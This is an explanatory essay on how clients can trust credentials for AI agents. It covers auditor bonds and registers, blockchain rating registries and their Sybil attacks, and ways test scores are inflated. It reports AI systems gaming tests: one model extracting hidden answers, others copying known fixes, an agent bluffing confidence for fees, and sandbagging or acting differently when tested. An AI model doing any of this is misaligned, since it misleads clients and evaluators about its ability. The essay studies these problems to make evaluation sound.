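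Test results vary by chance, so the rules also have to allow for honest differences. Suppose the laboratory loses its bond when a re-test on new clauses finds at least 12 fewer correct summaries out of 200. An honest laboratory would lose its bond in about 2 percent of re-tests, at an average cost of roughly $20 per credential. The rule usually catches large lies, such as a score of 182 for an agent that is right 80 percent of the time. But if the agent is right 88 percent of the time, the laboratory would lose its bond in only about one re-test in eight. The average penalty for signing a score of 182 would then be about $120, far below the $1,000 in the example.

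A bond also does not protect against the biased mix of clauses, because an auditor who draws new clauses in the same proportions will confirm the score. For tasks that nobody can repeat cheaply, a bond has little effect because the laboratory is very unlikely to lose it.

The law can impose a similar penalty without a deposit. Edelman suggests holding certifiers liable when they fall short of a reasonable standard of care. Investors have tried this with credit rating agencies, with mixed results. Certifiers are unlikely to accept liability voluntarily, and TRUSTe's terms told users not to rely on its certifications. As a cheaper measure, Edelman proposes making certifiers publish the complaints they receive or having a regulator collect them. Chan and colleagues leave open what a client should be able to claim when an agent's certificate turns out to be wrong.

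### California's register of AI auditors

California has begun to regulate AI auditors. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, titled "Artificial intelligence: auditors: registration" (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), and SB 813. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, says in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework". Companies do not have to obtain an audit to do business in California, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), although the CBS headline suggests they do. But an audit may reduce a company's legal liability for harm.

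From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts a covered AI audit in California must register with a state agency. Registered auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years. They may not review their own earlier work or take on an audit when a financial or other interest would be expected to impair their objectivity. They also may not assign anyone who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Gujarat also had rules meant to keep auditors independent before the experiment, but they didn't stop false reports while plants chose and paid their auditors.

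The laws cover companies' conduct, not an agent's competence. Mondaq reports that a covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A laboratory that only counts correct summaries of indemnification clauses would probably fall outside that definition. An auditor on the register could confirm that Agent B's provider has every control the law requires without learning how often Agent B confuses the parties.

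The register could still help with competence credentials in a limited way. Applicants must list their accreditations, describe their services and file a standard operating procedure that refers to applicable standards, including those of the International Organization for Standardization and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A client could check these entries to see whether a laboratory has relevant qualifications.

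SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of Independent Verification Organizations, which receive their own credential from the state. On 18 September, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines in both laws forward by about a year. His order also raises the possibility of placing these organizations inside the companies that build the most advanced models.

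## Relying on ratings and past results

The law firm could also rely on ratings from Agent B's earlier clients instead of a laboratory. Ratings are free to a new client and come from real contracts rather than test clauses. But nobody examines the raters, so a provider can pose as its own satisfied customers. This is a form of Sybil attack, in which one party uses many false identities to imitate independent users or raters.

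### How ERC-8004 collects ratings

ERC-8004, a draft standard for the Ethereum blockchain, lets anyone publish and read ratings of agents. According to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), people from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025, and its first two registries went live in January 2026. Singh writes for Alchemy, which sells blockchain services to agent developers.

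The standard defines three registries (identity, reputation and validation), each a program that runs on the blockchain. For Agent B, they would work like this:

1. The provider enters Agent B in the identity registry and receives a numbered token that proves ownership. The token points to a registration file with the agent's name, a description and the addresses of its services, such as its A2A agent card.
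2. The planning agent reads the file and asks the reputation registry for Agent B's ratings. It has to list the clients whose ratings it wants to include, and the registry returns their average.
3. Agent B does the work outside the blockchain. The client might pay through x402, a protocol for small payments between programs.
4. The client submits a feedback record with Agent B's number, the client's own blockchain address, a score and up to two tags that name what the score measures. It can add a link to a longer file that describes the task and includes proof of payment. If the client later withdraws the record, the registry marks it as withdrawn but doesn't delete it.
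5. For more important work, the provider can use the validation registry to ask a named validator to check a result. The validator might repeat the work with its own money at stake, or check a TEE attestation, and then publishes a score from 0 to 100.

*ERC-8004* now lets any blockchain address rate any agent, except the addresses of the agent's registered owner and operators. In an earlier version, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) had the agent authorise a client to rate it when it accepted the task. A later version, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, kept this requirement and limited scores to between 0 and 100, but acknowledged that Sybil attacks were still possible. A provider could authorise its own false clients and withhold permission from a real one that seemed likely to complain. Dropping the permission requirement made it easier for both honest critics and attackers to rate agents.

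### The registries in May 2026

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected every registration and rating on three blockchains from launch to 13 May 2026 and found 173,473 registered agents.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
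| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

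Few of the registrations belong to agents that a client could hire. The paper's abstract says the 3, 4 and 15 percent have a "live" service, but the researchers checked only that each registration file listed one, so the share of working agents could be even lower. On Ethereum, 53 percent of registrations had no link to a file. On BNB Smart Chain, most files were valid, but many were copies. Across the three chains, 49,187 agents shared one stock description of a trading agent, almost all of them on BNB Smart Chain.

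A provider may want to reserve an identity before launch, so an empty registration isn't necessarily dishonest. Platforms also register agents for other people. For example, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. Still, the number of registrations is a poor guide to how many agents are available. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a separate study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that also found many registrations and little activity. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) contains only 980 ratings, from 197 addresses.

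### How certain the Sybil count is

A new blockchain address normally needs a little money before it can pay the transaction fee for a rating. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's address to the address that first sent it money, then to that address's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose money came from the same source, even across blockchains. If Agent B's provider opened 50 addresses, funded them from one account and had each rate Agent B, this method would flag all 50.

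However, shared funding doesn't prove deception. A company might fund addresses for several departments that each used an agent and rated it honestly. Strangers who bought their first coins from the same exchange could also share a funder, and Xiong and colleagues don't describe removing exchanges' addresses. They also report no comparison with known cases, so the error rate is unknown. The method misses attackers who fund each address from a different source, and it leaves out addresses that received their first money from a smart contract (a program on the blockchain).

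The behaviour of the largest groups is better evidence of coordination. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents. These made up about three-quarters of all ratings on that chain, and 73 percent of them gave a score of exactly 70. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 reviewers. Each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 addresses made no transactions afterwards. A monitoring service could produce similar patterns without meaning to deceive anyone, but a client should still count all of its addresses as one reviewer.

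The flagged ratings didn't always raise scores. Among agents that also had other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but raised them by a median of 9 on BNB Smart Chain. On Ethereum, the flagged reviewers rated 81 percent of the rated agents with a valid file and a declared service, compared with 26 percent of all rated agents. Whoever controlled those reviewers seems to have concentrated on agents that clients might hire.

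### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Even if many of the flags were wrong, the scores would have other serious faults. Xiong and colleagues set four conditions a score must meet before clients can trust it, and found that the reputation registry meets none.

| Condition | What they found | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings in an average measure the same thing on the same scale | Scores tagged "review" mixed a 0–5 scale with a 0–100 scale, and some scores were revenues in dollars | A list of tags with fixed units and ranges, and one standard tag for an overall rating |
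| A few raters can't move the score far | One rating can move an average to any value | A median or trimmed average, a limit on values and a limit on each reviewer's influence |
| Each rating reflects a real interaction | Between 98.7 and 100 percent of ratings had no evidence of one | A required link to a payment or task, or at least separate counts of ratings with and without evidence |
| Manipulation costs more than it can earn | The typical attack cost a few cents or less | A cost that rises with the value at stake, such as a deposit that a reviewer can lose in a dispute |

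They also recommend hiding inactive registrations from searches, and applying limits to each funder instead of each address.

One rating can do so much damage because the registry takes a plain average and accepts scores as large as 10³⁸, positive or negative. If an agent has n ratings averaging m, an attacker can move the average to any target t with a single rating of (n + 1)t − nm. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, so a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

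Limiting scores to 100 would prevent this attack, but an attacker could still submit several top ratings. Raising the average of n ratings from m to t takes n(t − m) ÷ (100 − t) ratings of 100, rounded up. An agent with four ratings that average 80 would need four more to reach 90. In the data, the median agent needed only one, so the attack cost a single transaction fee. There was also little to steal, since the median agent among the Base agents whose payments the researchers could trace had received 70 cents in total, although that was still 259 times the cost of the attack.

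A median is harder to manipulate because an attacker needs about half of the ratings to control it. But rated agents had an average of only two to seven ratings, depending on the chain, so an attacker would typically need only a few. Limits on each funder would probably help more, at least until attackers learned to fund their addresses separately. Xiong and colleagues did not build or test any of these changes.

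A client can already protect itself by counting only ratings from clients it knows. The law firm could list 30 other law firms, and an attacker would then have to corrupt one of them or steal its keys. But few of those firms may have used Agent B. The standard's designers expect other services to assess the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that these services did not yet exist.

### Ratings with proof of payment

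Singh advises clients to ignore unfiltered averages and rely on ratings from known clients or ratings with proof of payment. In the data so far, ratings with proof of payment were no better as evidence than ratings without it. On Base, 92.6 percent of the 770 ratings with proof of payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among ratings with no evidence. Ethereum had only two ratings with proof of payment, both from flagged reviewers.

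The main reason is that the registry doesn't check the receipts, so a reviewer can invent one or copy somebody else's from the public blockchain. On Base, 669 ratings cited a code that matched a real transfer, but 668 of those transfers went into one shared escrow account, which holds clients' money until the job is done. The transfers therefore didn't show which agent each client was paying.

Xiong and colleagues want the protocol to confirm that the payment reached the agent's registered wallet before the client rated it. That would stop invented receipts, but a provider could still pay its own agent through false clients. Suppose 100 false clients each pay Agent B $7 for a summary, and the payment platform keeps 5 percent. The provider gets back $665 of its $700, so the 100 ratings cost it $35 plus transaction fees. At the median fee on Base, 100 ratings without receipts would cost 27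 cents. Requiring a verified receipt would therefore make false ratings much more expensive, but the added cost would be the platform's fee, not the full price of the work.

The rule would also exclude most current raters. Only 6.2 percent of reviewers on Base had made any payment of the kind x402 uses during the study. Some of the others may have used free agents or paid in another way, and the rule would discard their ratings along with the false ones.

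### Changes since May

ERC-8004 was still a draft in September 2026, when Singh counted more than twenty networks with its identity and reputation registries. He describes the same open rule on who may rate, free choice of tags and optional proof of payment. Xiong and colleagues sent their findings to the Ethereum team and included its comments in their paper, but clients apparently still used the design they had criticised.

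The validation registry is further behind. Xiong and colleagues found no validation registry on the main networks they studied, and Singh reports that its designers withdrew it for rework with TEE specialists. In the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004* (2026), outside developers have proposed an extension for checks by several validators. Two more draft agent standards entered Ethereum's repository in October, but EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* describes them as covering group decisions and discovery, not ratings.

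Meanwhile, registrations have multiplied. ASPERN, a little-known website that tracks investments run by software, counted 941,317 registrations in October, and 22 percent of them had a readable file. ASPERN may cover more blockchains than Xiong and colleagues did, so the two totals aren't directly comparable.

### When the raters are honest

Even honest ratings from real clients reflect only what the clients notice, and swapped parties in a summary are easy to miss. If clients notice one wrong summary in five, an agent that is right half the time will satisfy them 90 percent of the time, while Agent B, which is right 91 percent of the time, will satisfy them 98 percent of the time. The weaker agent's ratings would look nearly as good. Ratings work better for tasks where failure is obvious, such as writing code that either runs or doesn't.

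An agent can also take advantage of a good reputation. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a user who can do a task herself or pay an agent to do it. Before each task, the agent privately learns whether its chance of success is high or low, and tells the user one or the other. An honest agent always tells the truth, while a strategic agent says whatever will earn it the most in fees, which it receives even if it fails. The user doesn't know which type the agent is or how able it is, and she sees the result only if she delegates. The model also applies to many users who share the same public information, as they would with an honest rating system.

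Suppose a correct summary is worth $100 to the law firm, paying a lawyer to write one costs $50, and Agent B charges $10. The firm gains by delegating if the agent's chance of success is above 60 percent. Agent B has a 95 percent chance on simple clauses and a 40 percent chance on complicated ones, so the firm wants to delegate only the simple ones.

If the firm believed everything Agent B told it, Agent B could claim to be confident about a complicated clause and collect $10. When the summary turned out wrong, the firm would attribute the mistake to the 5 percent failure rate on simple clauses. Agent B would lose nothing by bluffing, so it would not stay honest. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is never an equilibrium (a stable outcome in which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour) in their two-round model.

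How often a trusted agent bluffs depends on whether one failure would end the user's trust. Suppose the user delegates only when the agent reports high confidence. If she would still trust the agent after a failure, a strategic agent bluffs on every hard task, however much it cares about future income, because it collects the fee without losing any later ones. If a single failure would end her trust, Agent B has a 60 percent chance of losing later fees when it bluffs on a complicated clause. It then bluffs every time only if today's fee is worth more to it than 60 percent of those later fees. Otherwise it bluffs some of the time, and does so more often when the user trusts it more.

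One failure may not harm an agent with a long record of good ratings, so the law firm shouldn't take such an agent's word that it can handle a difficult clause.

Arghal and colleagues also had a language model play the agent and told the model its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56 percent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. The theory predicted even more bluffing. Where bluffing every time was the only equilibrium, the model bluffed 72 percent of the time, partly because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

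In a second test, the model answered real mathematics questions and estimated how likely its answers were to be correct. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 10 percentage points outside the game and by 19 points in it. When the model was at least 90 percent confident in an answer, it was correct 87 percent of the time outside the game and 74 percent of the time in it.

Both tests used formulas in place of human users, and the researchers set the incentives, so the results don't measure how often commercial agents bluff. In the model, users always learn whether a delegated task succeeded. Where errors go unnoticed, as with the law firm's clauses, bluffing would be even safer for the agent.

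Arghal and colleagues calculate from the bluffing they measured in the first test that a user who believed the reports would lose 68 percent of the benefit of delegation. A user who knew exactly how the agent bluffs would recover less than a third of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs. A competence credential could supply some of that information. If the law firm knew from a test that Agent B does worse on mutual clauses than on one-way ones, it would rely less on Agent B's account of which clauses are hard.

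### New agents and discarded identities

A new agent has no ratings, however good it is. Even an agent with three good ratings out of three could be only 44 percent reliable, by the confidence interval formula given earlier. If clients hire only agents with long records, a newcomer never gets the work it needs to build one. Established agents have the same problem when they move to another blockchain, because their ratings stay on the one where clients submitted them. For 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, Xiong and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the two sets of scores.

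A provider whose agent has a bad record can also benefit from starting again with a blank one, since a new identity costs little more than a transaction fee. In the earlier pricing example, clients pay $5 per summary to an agent they know is right half the time, and $7 to one they know nothing about. The provider of the weak agent can earn $2 more per summary by registering it again under a new name. As more providers of weak agents do this, the price for all newcomers falls towards $5. An honest newcomer that is right 90 percent of the time then earns only about $5 per summary until it has enough ratings to charge $9.

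A registration fee would make identities more expensive to replace. If the fee were $200, a weak provider would lose money by starting again unless it could sell more than 100 summaries before low ratings drove buyers away. An honest provider would also pay the fee, but only once.

*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, would let an agent link its registrations on several blockchains to one main identity. Penalties would stay with the main identity, so an agent could not escape a penalty on one chain by unlinking that registration and adding a new one. The provider could still abandon the main identity. A registry could make this harder by checking the provider's legal identity and carrying penalties over to any new agent from the same company.

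Providers can also buy a good record. An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can sell, and Singh warns that the ratings go with it. Transfers are public, so a client can ignore ratings from before the last transfer. But the client would not see a sale in which the old owner handed over the private key instead of transferring the token.

Testing is a quicker way for a good newcomer to prove itself, because a laboratory can test Agent B before the agent has any clients. A provider that discards an identity has to pay for another test and pass it. Once Agent B has clients, the law firm can compare their ratings with the laboratory's score, provided that some of those clients had a lawyer check the summaries.

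## How test scores are inflated

A laboratory's score is harder to fake than a rating, but a provider can still raise it without improving its agent. Some methods require no lying, and the credential's signatures and hashes stay valid whichever method is used. Most measurements of this inflation come from public tests of coding and other technical work, where programs do the grading and researchers can inspect the tasks. It could be larger or smaller on a test of contract summaries.

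### Tasks the model has already seen

Developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the internet. If that text included a test task and its answer, the model may recall the answer instead of working it out. Researchers call this contamination. Suppose an agent is right on 80 percent of new clauses, but 40 of the laboratory's 200 clauses come from published contracts that were in its model's training data, along with a lawyer's commentary. If the agent gets all 40 right, it will score about 168 out of 200, or 84 percent, and the provider may not know that contamination raised the score.

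The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems that OpenAI released in 2024. Each is a bug report from an open-source project, and the model has to write a fix without seeing the tests that grade it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that for some problems, all three models the company checked, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

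That case also depended on a faulty grader. OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of them, or 59.4 percent. The tests for 35.5 percent of the 138 accepted only one way of writing the fix, and those for another 18.8 percent checked for features that the description left out. Such tests reject correct work, which lowers the scores of uncontaminated models. A model that has seen the original fix can meet the unstated requirements, so the faults reward contamination. The 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the full set of 500 problems, because OpenAI picked ones that models tended to fail. The 82 faulty problems are about 16 percent of the full set.

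OpenAI then recommended a harder set, SWE-bench Pro. The pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after a second audit estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. A review by software agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, while a panel of engineers found 249. Some of these faults raise scores directly, such as weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers cited weak tests more often than any other fault, in 9.4 percent of all tasks, compared with 4.1 percent in the other review.

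A contract test can have the same combination of faults. If the laboratory's reference answer for a clause is wrong, a careful agent loses a point and an agent whose model was trained on the answer key gains one.

A laboratory can look for contamination by comparing an agent's score on published clauses with its score on new clauses of similar difficulty. If the laboratory uses 200 of each and the agent scores around 80 percent, a gap of less than about 8 points could be due to chance. The best remedy is to write new tasks and keep them private. OpenAI also recommends this, but calls it resource-intensive. For the law firm's task, lawyers would have to draft clauses or obtain them from confidential contracts.

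### The best of many attempts

A provider can also take a fair test many times and report only the best result. Suppose it prepares ten variants of an agent, each right 80 percent of the time, and a laboratory tests each on a different set of 200 clauses. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays from the true value by chance, is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200), or 2.8 percentage points. On average, the highest of ten independent scores is 1.54 standard errors above the true value. The top-scoring variant will score about 80 + 1.54 × 2.8, or 84 percent, although it is no better than the other nine. The highest score would be inflated by an average of 1.6 points with two variants and about 7 points with 100.

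The gain is smaller if every attempt uses the same clauses, because a hard set lowers the scores of all the variants. In the earlier example, where only 20 of Agent B's 200 answers varied from run to run, the best of ten runs would average about 185 correct, compared with 182 for a single run.

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many unreleased variants there and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. To measure how much chance alone could add to a score, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

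LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error for those two scores overlap. They do, but a provider that publishes only the higher score benefits from that random error. LMArena has a better objection to the paper's simulation, in which ten variants added about 100 points. The researchers chose the spread of the simulated scores, and elsewhere in the paper they give a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects the bias to disappear as new votes come in. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on it.

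New votes correct a live leaderboard, but a competence credential has a fixed score, so an inflated one stays inflated until somebody tests the agent again. The developer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first reply ignored a separate problem, which is that letting companies hide their lower scores encourages them to submit dozens of variants. Under its updated policy of September 2025, LMArena still listed only generally available models.

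Outsiders can't easily correct for hidden attempts, because they don't know how many there were or how similar the variants were. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated that 27 similar variants require the same statistical correction as between 5 and 19 unrelated ones. They also examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on another public ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher model's lead was too small to count as evidence that it was better, even if its provider had made only one attempt. A client choosing between two agents with similar scores would therefore often be unable to tell which is better.

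A lucky score tends to fall when the laboratory tests the agent on new clauses. But a drop from 84 to 80 percent could be chance, so one re-test seldom proves that the provider picked its best result. It is better to let the provider choose a variant using its own private tests, then have the laboratory test that variant once on clauses the provider hasn't seen. The provider can still look for its best agent, but luck in its private tests doesn't carry over to the official score. Singh and colleagues would also require the site to publish every result, and they suggest limiting each provider to about three private variants at a time.

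### Passing without doing the work

Some agents satisfy the grader without doing the task. Suppose a program grades Agent B's summaries by searching each for the correct sentence, such as "the supplier indemnifies the customer". A summary would pass even if it also said, wrongly, that the customer indemnifies the supplier. Lawyers would reject that summary, but hiring them costs more than running a program.

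Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited ten popular agent tests in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Seven had flaws in their grading and seven in their tasks. On the airline part of τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, a program that returned only empty answers scored 38 percent and beat an agent based on GPT-4o. Some customer requests were deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader counted an empty answer as a correct refusal. A laboratory can easily catch this kind of flaw by running an agent that does nothing through its test before testing other agents.

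Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, an automated system that looks for ways to get a high score without doing the work. It got near-perfect scores on nine of ten agent tests without solving a single task. Repairs reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly all to less than 10 percent on four of the tests, although another attacker might find flaws that BenchJack missed. The audit shows what a determined cheat could do, but it is little evidence of how often ordinary agents cheat.

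METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50 percent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated.

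| How METR counted runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. It also says the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says it didn't change its conclusions as a result.

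Cheating also helps to explain the high scores on SWE-bench Pro. Its tasks are based on changes that programmers have already made, so an agent with access to a project's history or the internet can look up the answer. Jain, writing for Cursor, which sells a coding tool, reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that one version of Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the known fix in 63 percent of its successful solutions. Scores fell sharply when the testers closed off access. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models copied stored solutions. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a repaired set-up that hides the history and blocks the main website where the projects are stored, but warns that the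 repairs may be incomplete.

A sudden jump on one test can be a sign that the score is inflated. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a model in training that gained 20 percent on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend without improving on other tests. The developers became suspicious and found that the model was getting the solutions from stored project history.

Smaller gains are harder to spot from scores, so a laboratory has to review the transcripts. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, applied four checks to runs that had already received a pass:

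- The test's own grader gives the same result when somebody runs it again on the saved output.
- The transcript shows where the answer came from.
- The agent's final report contains no serious false claim of success.
- The result stays the same kind (pass, partial or fail) over five runs.

Only 19 of 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, met all four conditions. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, 76 of 180 did. The most common problem on Terminal-Bench was that the agent passed in some runs and failed in others. The low figures on the two tests don't mean that most passes came from cheating.

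The rate of passes with no traceable work on Agents' Last Exam ranged from 1 in 22 for Claude Opus 5 to 10 in 21 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The check can miss cheating. Sediqin and colleagues at the AI company Centific planted correct answers in the outputs of runs that had passed it. The check flagged 36 of 38 planted answers that appeared without any source, but only 2 of 45 that the agent's own code had written to the file. An agent that invents an answer and has a script print it would therefore usually go undetected.

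### More time and help in the test than in service

An agent can earn its score honestly and still disappoint clients if its provider spends more on running it for the test than for paid work. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), from the company Mercor, measured the effect of time on 26 engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft. The full time limit was 4 to 18 hours, and six models were tested with limits ranging from 1/128 of that to the full time. Every model scored higher with more time. On five of the tasks, raising the limit from half to full added 10 points to the scores of Claude Opus and GPT Sol.

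The time limit also affected which model came first. GPT-6 Astra did better than Claude Fable 5.2 when time was short, but Fable had the highest score at the full limit, 54.6 percent compared with 44.2. A provider that could choose the limit could therefore favor its own agent.

Extra attempts can also raise a score. When Cole and colleagues took the best of eight attempts at each task, Fable's score rose from 54.6 to 68.3 percent. This overstates what a provider could gain, because Cole and colleagues used the final grades to pick the best attempts. Agents that used their own checks to pick an attempt kept about half the gain. The tasks were also much longer than summarising a clause, and Mercor had chosen them because leading models found them hard, so Agent B's gains could be quite different.

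A provider could also give its agent human help. If the provider runs the test on its own servers, it could have a lawyer correct the summaries before the laboratory receives them. A lawyer who caught half of the mistakes would raise an agent's score from 80 to 90 percent. The laboratory can prevent this by running the agent on its own machines. If the provider won't allow that, the laboratory can send all 200 clauses at once and require each answer within a minute, which leaves people very little time to read them.

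A client may notice that the agent finishes paid jobs much faster, or with far fewer tokens, than its test record suggests. The remedy is to give each test task a fixed budget that matches the service on sale, like the cost limit in Agent B's credential. If the provider also sells a more expensive service, the laboratory can test it separately and report both scores.

### Choosing the most lenient laboratory

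Honest laboratories can give the same agent very different scores if they define a correct summary differently. A provider can read the laboratories' rules, compare the scores they have given similar agents, and choose the one likely to score its agent highest. The provider then gets a genuine credential without anyone falsifying anything. A laboratory that depends on providers' fees has a reason to compete by scoring leniently. The same commercial pressure led Gujarat's auditors to misreport pollution.

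A second laboratory can check for leniency by regrading the same summaries under the rule stated in the credential. Suppose the two laboratories disagree on 14 of the 200 summaries, and the first passed 12 of those 14. If they were equally strict, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1 percent of the time. The first laboratory's score is 5 points higher, a gap that a single re-test on new clauses couldn't reliably distinguish from chance. Regrading also doesn't require running the agent again.

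This check doesn't help if the written rule is too loose, since both laboratories will follow it. A registry can deal with both problems by setting one definition of a correct summary for all laboratories and choosing which of them tests each agent. Without a registry, the law firm has to judge the definition for itself.

### Agents that recognise a test

A test predicts an agent's later work only if the agent behaves the same way in both. An agent may be able to detect a test from the task's format or setting. It might then read each clause more carefully than it would for a client, and the credential would overstate the agent's usual performance.

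An agent may also score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This problem affects credentials whose results can bring restrictions. Suppose a registry requires human supervision for any agent that scores above a certain level on a hacking test. The provider benefits from a low score, and a model that understood the rule could have a reason to fail. A test of contract summaries doesn't create this incentive, because a low score only loses the provider business.

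METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol showed "substantial situational awareness" and reasoned about the evaluation environment, but it doesn't estimate how much this changed the model's scores. METR could read the model's raw written reasoning. It credits OpenAI with not training the model to alter that reasoning, because such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

METR also found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved openly, since this suggests that testers would notice more serious problems too. If future models misbehaved far less, METR might worry more, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. The argument makes sense, but it means testers can't tell from a clean record alone whether a model behaves well or hides its bad behaviour.

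The purpose of a credential should also determine how the issuer counts cheating. A law firm that wants to avoid hiring a weak agent is safer if the issuer counts cheating as failure. For a regulator that wants to know whether a model is dangerous, that rule is the least cautious because it gives the lowest estimate of the model's ability, a time horizon of 11.3 hours in METR's case. METR relied on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, rather than the time horizon, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other models on software and research tasks.

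Deliberate failure sometimes leaves statistical traces. On 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each, random guessing gives about 50 correct answers. Guessing would produce a score of 30 or lower less than once in a thousand attempts, so an agent with such a score probably knew some of the answers and avoided them. An agent that kept its score near 50 would leave no such trace. It is also worth investigating a new version that scores below the old one on a single restricted skill while improving at everything related to it. The best general remedy is to make test tasks look like ordinary work, with real documents and the usual tools, so that the agent has fewer clues that it is being tested.

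### What an issuer can do, and what it costs

Hidden tasks protect against contamination and against agents tuned to known cases. In *OWE-Bench*, agents could practise on some cases but not on others, and they scored 18 points lower on average on the hidden ones. The graders also ran separately from the agents' workspace. Before accepting a task, Mercor told agents to try to score highly on it without doing the intended work. Cole and colleagues gave zero to any run in which cheating affected the graded work, and this changed the scores of only 8 of 2,912 runs.

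However, outsiders can't repeat a test whose tasks are secret. An issuer can let an auditor see the tasks in confidence, or publish each set after retiring it. Once a set is published, anyone can repeat the old test on the old configuration, but later models may have been trained on the answers. Replacing the tasks also makes scores harder to compare over time. If the laboratory draws a new set of 200 clauses for each test, the score of an unchanged agent that is right 80 percent of the time will differ by at least 5 points between two tests about one time in five.

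Declaring every attempt makes a result easier to reproduce, because a second laboratory can follow the same plan and compare averages instead of trying to match the best run. The provider gives up some secrecy, since the record would reveal variants it never released, but the issuer could list those by number instead of name.

Transcript review is partly repeatable. Sediqin and colleagues re-ran the graders five times on the same saved outputs and got identical verdicts on all 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam. Checks that needed no language model judgement accounted for 77 percent of the rejected passes on that benchmark and 87 percent on Terminal-Bench. A language model made other decisions, such as whether an unexplained answer counts as cheating, by a majority of three votes, and a different model might decide differently. The agent's results also varied between runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6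 moved between pass, partial and fail on 25 percent of 87 tasks in one round of repeats, and on 46 percent of 50 of those tasks in another.

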